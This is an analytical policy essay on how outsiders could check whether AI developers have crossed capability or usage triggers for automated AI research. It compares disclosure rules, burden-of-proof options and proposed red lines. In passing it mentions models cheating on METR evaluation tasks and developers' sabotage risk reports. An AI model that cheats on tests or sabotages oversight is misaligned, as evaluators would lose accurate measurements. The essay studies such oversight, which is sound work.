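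California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Faster research does not meet this definition, so a developer could probably comply fully without saying how much its research had sped up. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The reported complaint is about past incidents and the company's culture, not the pace of its research.

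New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. An outsider could not tell from the frameworks or the reports whether a developer had met a usage trigger.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does more for outside testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which describes how they have used it, including to develop other models. The report is closer to what a usage trigger needs, but a description of use doesn't measure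 a speedup, and the public may never see the report. As Chan and colleagues note, the AI Act also requires some disclosure of training compute, which many companies have stopped publishing.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that developers and industry bodies share information on trends and risks in research automation, and that Congress pass a transparency law covering risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and specifications of how models should behave. Whistleblower protection would be especially useful for usage triggers, because auditors can't easily ask for records they haven't been told about. IFP also wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models.

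These proposals are part of a broader IFP plan to identify which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage companies that cross one to move resources to safety work or other uses. A government could not apply such thresholds fairly without comparable figures from each company. IFP argues that transparency is worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small, because the measures cost little and would help policymakers avoid overreacting hastily.

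The table compares both disclosure lists with Anthropic's policy, SB 53 and the EU rules.

| Item | Audience | What now requires it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability trigger** | | |
| Model version tested | Public | SB 53 requires reports on newly released models; Anthropic's policy also covers some internal ones |
| Access terms | Public | SB 53 requires the extent of third-party involvement, but not the terms |
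| Elicitation effort | Public summary; auditor for details | No specific duty in SB 53 or Anthropic's policy |
| Task results | Public summary; auditor for details | Anthropic's policy requires results; SB 53 requires a summary |
| Rule linking results to the trigger | Public | SB 53 requires a description of how the developer assesses thresholds, but not a rule fixed before testing |
| Notice of stronger internal models | Public and government | Anthropic's policy, if Anthropic judges the added risk significant |
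| **Usage trigger** | | |
| Metrics and baseline fixed in advance | Public, or auditor if sensitive | None |
| Constant definitions | Public | None |
| Sampling rules | Public | None |
| Underlying records | Auditor | None; Anthropic's compulsory review covers the report |
| Compute and headcount | Auditor and government | The AI Act requires some training compute figures; no duty on headcount |
| Reporting schedule | Public | Anthropic's policy, every three to six months; SB 53 requires regular summaries of internal-use risk for the state |
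| Log of method changes | Public | Anthropic's policy logs changes to the policy, but not to its measurements |

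## Reaching a verdict when the evidence is partial or conflicting

Developers have to disclose so little about their research speed that an outsider will often have only a test score and a published speedup figure. These can disagree and both be right, because the score concerns how much AI could speed up research, and the figure concerns how much it has. It therefore makes sense to reach separate verdicts on the capability trigger and the usage trigger, and to say what new fact would change each.

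### Four combinations of test result and reported speedup

In the table, a high test result means the model completes most of a realistic set of research tasks on its own. A high speedup means the developer reports progress at about twice the counterfactual baseline or more.

| Outside test | Reported speedup | Possible explanations | Next check | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | AI is speeding up research a lot; or the tests are too easy and staff overestimate their gains | Test the model on unpublished research questions; compare the speedup with benchmark trends | Treat both triggers as met |
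| High | Low | Staff have only just received the model; reviewers or processors hold research back; the tests are too tidy; the developer's baseline is too high | Ask for the speedup month by month, and when staff began using the model | Capability trigger met, as far as the tasks cover it; usage trigger open |
| Low | High | Staff use a stronger internal model; AI helps with many small pieces of work; the figure measures productivity; staff or compute grew; the evaluator ran the model badly | Ask what the figure measures, then test the best internal model | Usage trigger met; capability trigger open |
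| Low | Low | AI adds little so far; or the outsider tested an old model and the figure is out of date or too low | Ask whether a stronger model exists, and when the data behind the figure end | Neither met, until the next model or report |

Even when capability and usage triggers agree, both can be wrong in the same direction. A forum thread by wunan discusses a system card in which a developer's research tests were all close to saturation and heavy users reported a median gain of 2x, with a mean above 3x. Taken at face value, these results implied faster progress than even aggressive forecasts predicted. One participant didn't believe the reported gain, because METR's first productivity trial had shown how easily people overestimate AI's help.

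### Strong tests and a reported speedup of 1.2x

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model completes 80% of a set of research tasks that each take a specialist a week. The developer reports that AI made its progress 1.2 times as fast over the past 26 weeks.

Timing could explain the mismatch. If staff had the model for only the last four weeks, and the speedup before then was 1.1x, it must have been 1.75x in those four weeks to bring the average up to 1.2x. The developer's figure would then be accurate as an average but understate the current speedup.

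Bottlenecks could also explain it. In the illustrative model from the section on rates of progress, where compute supplies half of progress, a developer would see a speedup of about 1.2x if AI had doubled its researchers' output and a was 0.5. The new model could then be as good as the tests suggest. The developer may also have set its baseline too high. If its capabilities index rose 18 points in a year and it assumes the index would have risen 15 without AI, it will calculate a speedup of 1.2x, but the speedup is 1.8x if the index would have risen only 10.

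The easiest useful check is to ask the developer for monthly estimates of progress and the date when staff got the model. If progress didn't speed up after that date, the outsider can stop examining timing and ask how long experiments wait for processors and how the developer calculated its baseline.

Until then, the evaluator could defensibly say that the model probably meets a capability trigger such as OpenAI's High threshold, if the tasks resemble the engineering work that threshold covers. Anthropic's usage route is harder to assess because it also counts acceleration that the company expects. A reasonable verdict there would be "not shown to be met", to be reviewed once staff have used the model for two months.

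The outsider should not accept a speedup of 1.2x just because it sounds sensible. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Published figures can also be too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

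### Weak tests and a reported speedup of 2.5x

Now suppose the best model the evaluator can get completes only 20% of the same tasks, while the developer reports a 2.5x speedup.

The evaluator should first ask what has sped up. If staff are 2.5 times as productive, the same illustrative model, again with an a of 0.5, makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and most of the conflict disappears.

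If the developer really means progress, an outsider can work out how much of the research AI would have to be doing. With compute supplying half of progress as before, algorithms would have to improve at four times their usual rate. Even if a is 1, AI would have to do three-quarters of the researchers' work instantly. If a is 0.5, researchers' output would have to rise 16-fold, so AI would have to do about 94% of the work. A model that fails four out of five week-long tasks might manage three-quarters of the work if people cut it into small pieces, but 94% is hard to believe. So the developer probably has a better model in-house, or something other than AI is contributing.

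The next step would be to run the same tests on the strongest internal model, with the tools staff use, and to look at the growth in headcount and compute.

In the meantime, the outsider should treat the usage trigger as met. Reporting the figure brings the developer extra obligations, so there is less reason to suspect exaggeration, though a company about to sell shares may also want its progress to look fast. The outsider should withdraw the verdict if the figure turns out to measure productivity, or if hiring or extra processors explain most of it. The capability trigger remains undecided, because a weak result from a public model is little evidence of what a private one can do.

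Real evidence can be less clear than either example. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and was 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure were that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reader could reasonably conclude that this evidence neither proves a doubling nor rules one out, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

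### Who should bear the burden of proof

Under a deference rule, the developer's finding stands until someone refutes it. Under a default-safeguards rule, a high outside test result activates safeguards unless the developer opens records that show they aren't needed.

Anthropic's practice is close to deference. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the policy's central principle is trust, because it relies on flexibility and "strong argument" and Anthropic can change it at any time.

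Small changes in wording can also shift the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required only that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. Since July, this has to seem likely, so anyone who claims that Anthropic has met the trigger has more to show.

Deference produces few false alarms, since the developer knows most about its own research, but it can cause long delays. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At double the usual pace, a company makes more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. Even then, METR had not refuted Anthropic's finding. It called a crossing plausible, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. A strict deference rule would therefore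 have left the finding in place.

Deferring to a developer's finding also gives the developer a reason to keep its records secret, because critics usually need them to refute the finding. Anthropic opened many of its records anyway, so other motives can outweigh this one. McCandlish gave one such motive in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, saying that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture.

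The default-safeguards rule reverses the incentive. A developer with reassuring records would want to show them quickly, because the safeguards would apply until it did. Outsiders could therefore draw conclusions from a refusal. But the rule would cause more false alarms, because models do better on tidy test tasks than on real projects.

Developers could still game this rule by preventing a high result. They could deny access to their strongest model, or limit a public model's research abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The rule would therefore have to treat a refusal of access like a high result. The auditor would also have to choose which records to see, because the developer could otherwise show only the favorable ones.

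A low speedup doesn't rule out that a model has met a capability trigger, because the model may be able to automate research even if nobody has used it that way yet. To refute a test result that indicates this ability, the developer would need evidence that the test overstated it, such as the model's repeated failures on real projects similar to the test tasks.

How much proof to require should depend on what the safeguards cost. Let C be the cost of imposing safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and D the cost of going without safeguards that were needed. If p is the probability that they are needed, imposing them is better on average when

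p > C / (C + D)

If lacking a measure when it is needed would be nine times as harmful as adopting it needlessly, a probability of a crossing above 10% is enough to justify it. If the two harms are equal, as they might be for a long halt to development, the probability has to exceed 50%. Someone who thinks a crossing is plausible but less likely than not could therefore support better logging and monitoring but oppose a halt. This favours the default-safeguards rule for less disruptive measures and a heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to stop development, unless continuing would do far more harm than stopping.

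Anthropic has already acted without settling a capability question. When it became hard to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its own subjective assessments. It recommends going further across the industry, with developers making a strong argument for safety and third parties ideally deciding which arguments are adequate.

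### A red line at a two-month time horizon

A 2026 proposal would have developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher without AI might take to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts. The proposer concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about committing to something concrete in advance. The threshold is partly a response to OpenAI's Critical usage trigger, which may come too late because six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring two and a half years' worth of progress.

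Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and METR's estimates become unreliable well before that. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the whole confidence interval was below 350 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, but it extended far above 350 hours when METR discarded them. If a rule had required OpenAI to halt unless the evaluator could rule out a two-month horizon, OpenAI would have had to stop in June with those attempts discarded, but could have continued with them counted as failures.

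There may not be much time to fix this. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, though it expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's lower limit for Mythos Preview in the spring was 16 hours. From there, horizons would cross 350 hours in about 16 months, around the summer of 2027, if they grow tenfold a year, or in almost three years if they grow threefold.

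A more basic problem is that a model could cross the two-month line without being able to write the research paper the line is supposed to represent. The tasks behind METR's horizon are mostly well specified, while much of the difficulty of a paper is in deciding what to test and when to abandon an idea. In the Princeton-centred study, agents did the engineering but failed at these decisions. Research could also accelerate before any model reaches the line, since Anthropic's pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled while METR's standard estimates for public models were still far below two months.

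The independent body could reduce these problems by deciding in advance which tasks to use, how to treat cheating and how to handle wide intervals, and by insisting on access to unreleased models. At least until the measurements improve, I would be more inclined to treat crossing the line as a reason to inspect a developer's records than as a reason to halt its work.

### Forethought's two warning signs

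Davidson (2025) makes a more complete proposal in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson is worried about AI that could triple the pace of software progress, meaning AI progress from every source except compute. He wants developers to pause at either of two earlier warning signs unless they already have strong protective measures, including security that can withstand a state attacker.

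One sign is that the developer makes three years of software progress (at the 2020–23 pace) within 18 months, plausibly because of AI. If a developer used to halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, this would mean an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The long period makes a fluke less likely. Davidson would accept a year's progress in six months if AI is very likely the cause, so stronger evidence about the cause makes up for a shorter record.

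The other sign is that AI can do many research tasks alone. A developer might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them won't speed up research much. The test is good enough if it's very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple software progress. An outside test can meet that standard much more easily than it can measure the speedup.

If a model passes the test but the developer doubts that it would speed up research much, Davidson suggests pausing, giving the model to a few employees, and measuring its effect with a randomised trial and a survey. If the developer then decides to continue, it should revisit the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would make it pause. The developer therefore has to justify continuing. Davidson also wants a responsible outside organisation to sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any to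 improve capabilities rapidly.

Davidson gave another reason for outside sign-off in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. Companies can roughly estimate how much compute a rival has, but they can't see its software progress, so they may rush because they suspect the rival is about to pull ahead. If they knew the rival needed approval to accelerate, they would have less reason to hurry.

Davidson's warning would come earlier than Anthropic's trigger. In Anthropic's example, overall progress doubles only when algorithms improve at three times their usual rate, which is roughly Davidson's danger level. The doubling of software progress he treats as a warning would raise the overall rate to only about 1.5x. If compute accounts for half of progress, METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic implies software progress at about 2.8x. Six months at the normal rate followed by a year at 2.8x gives 3.3 years' worth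 of software progress in 18 months. By this rough calculation, which ignores differences between the baselines, Anthropic would have reached Davidson's first warning sign by October 2026.

Davidson was probably too optimistic about how easy it would be to find the cause. He expected it to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab" whether AI was responsible, but in the autumn both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence. The randomised trials he suggested have also become harder to run.

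### Why a usage trigger is still worth having

Automated research is dangerous because capabilities may advance faster than people can check them, and the strongest argument for a usage trigger is that it targets this danger. A trigger for full replacement of the staff would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. Tests of individual models can't show what thousands of agents and their human colleagues achieve together, or whether the gains will continue. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, a judgement that depended on looking inside the company.

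A usage trigger is useful even if outsiders can't verify it well. It gives the developer a reason to measure its own speed and publish a finding, which others can then dispute. Without one, Anthropic would have had less reason to publish its August speedup estimate, which METR challenged.

But a trigger that only the developer can apply may still fail when it matters most. Zinner points out that benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. Using forecasts reduces this delay but makes outside checks harder. Anthropic's November filing doesn't specify which future models it covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. Its redactions removed forecasts for future models, though METR had seen those forecasts.

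A capability trigger can provide an outside check because a strong result, though it can't establish how much research has sped up, can force the developer to open the records that would. Davidson argues for using both capability tests and measurements of the pace of progress because they catch different cases. Gradual acceleration, which he thought more likely, shows up in the pace of progress. If a new model could cause a sudden jump, tests can reveal this before most staff start using it.

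Anthropic allows for such a check in its policy, where it writes that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The April version included the same remark, and by July Anthropic had not added such a threshold for automated research. An early threshold could be quite crude, because a false alarm would do little harm if it led only to better logging and an audit.

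For example, once a model completed five of ten research tasks chosen by an outside evaluator, the developer might have 30 days to show an auditor its speedup records. Lighter safeguards would apply in the meantime, and the full ones would follow if the auditor's estimated range for the speedup included 2x. A reported speedup above 1.5x should also give the evaluator the right to test the developer's strongest internal model. These numbers are illustrative, but the developer and the evaluator would have to agree on the actual ones before the results came in.

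This arrangement would still miss a developer that understated its speedup if its models failed the set tasks but helped with many small pieces of work. It would also need new tasks as models improved. If every new model passed, every release would lead to an audit, and auditing the developer on a fixed schedule would be simpler.
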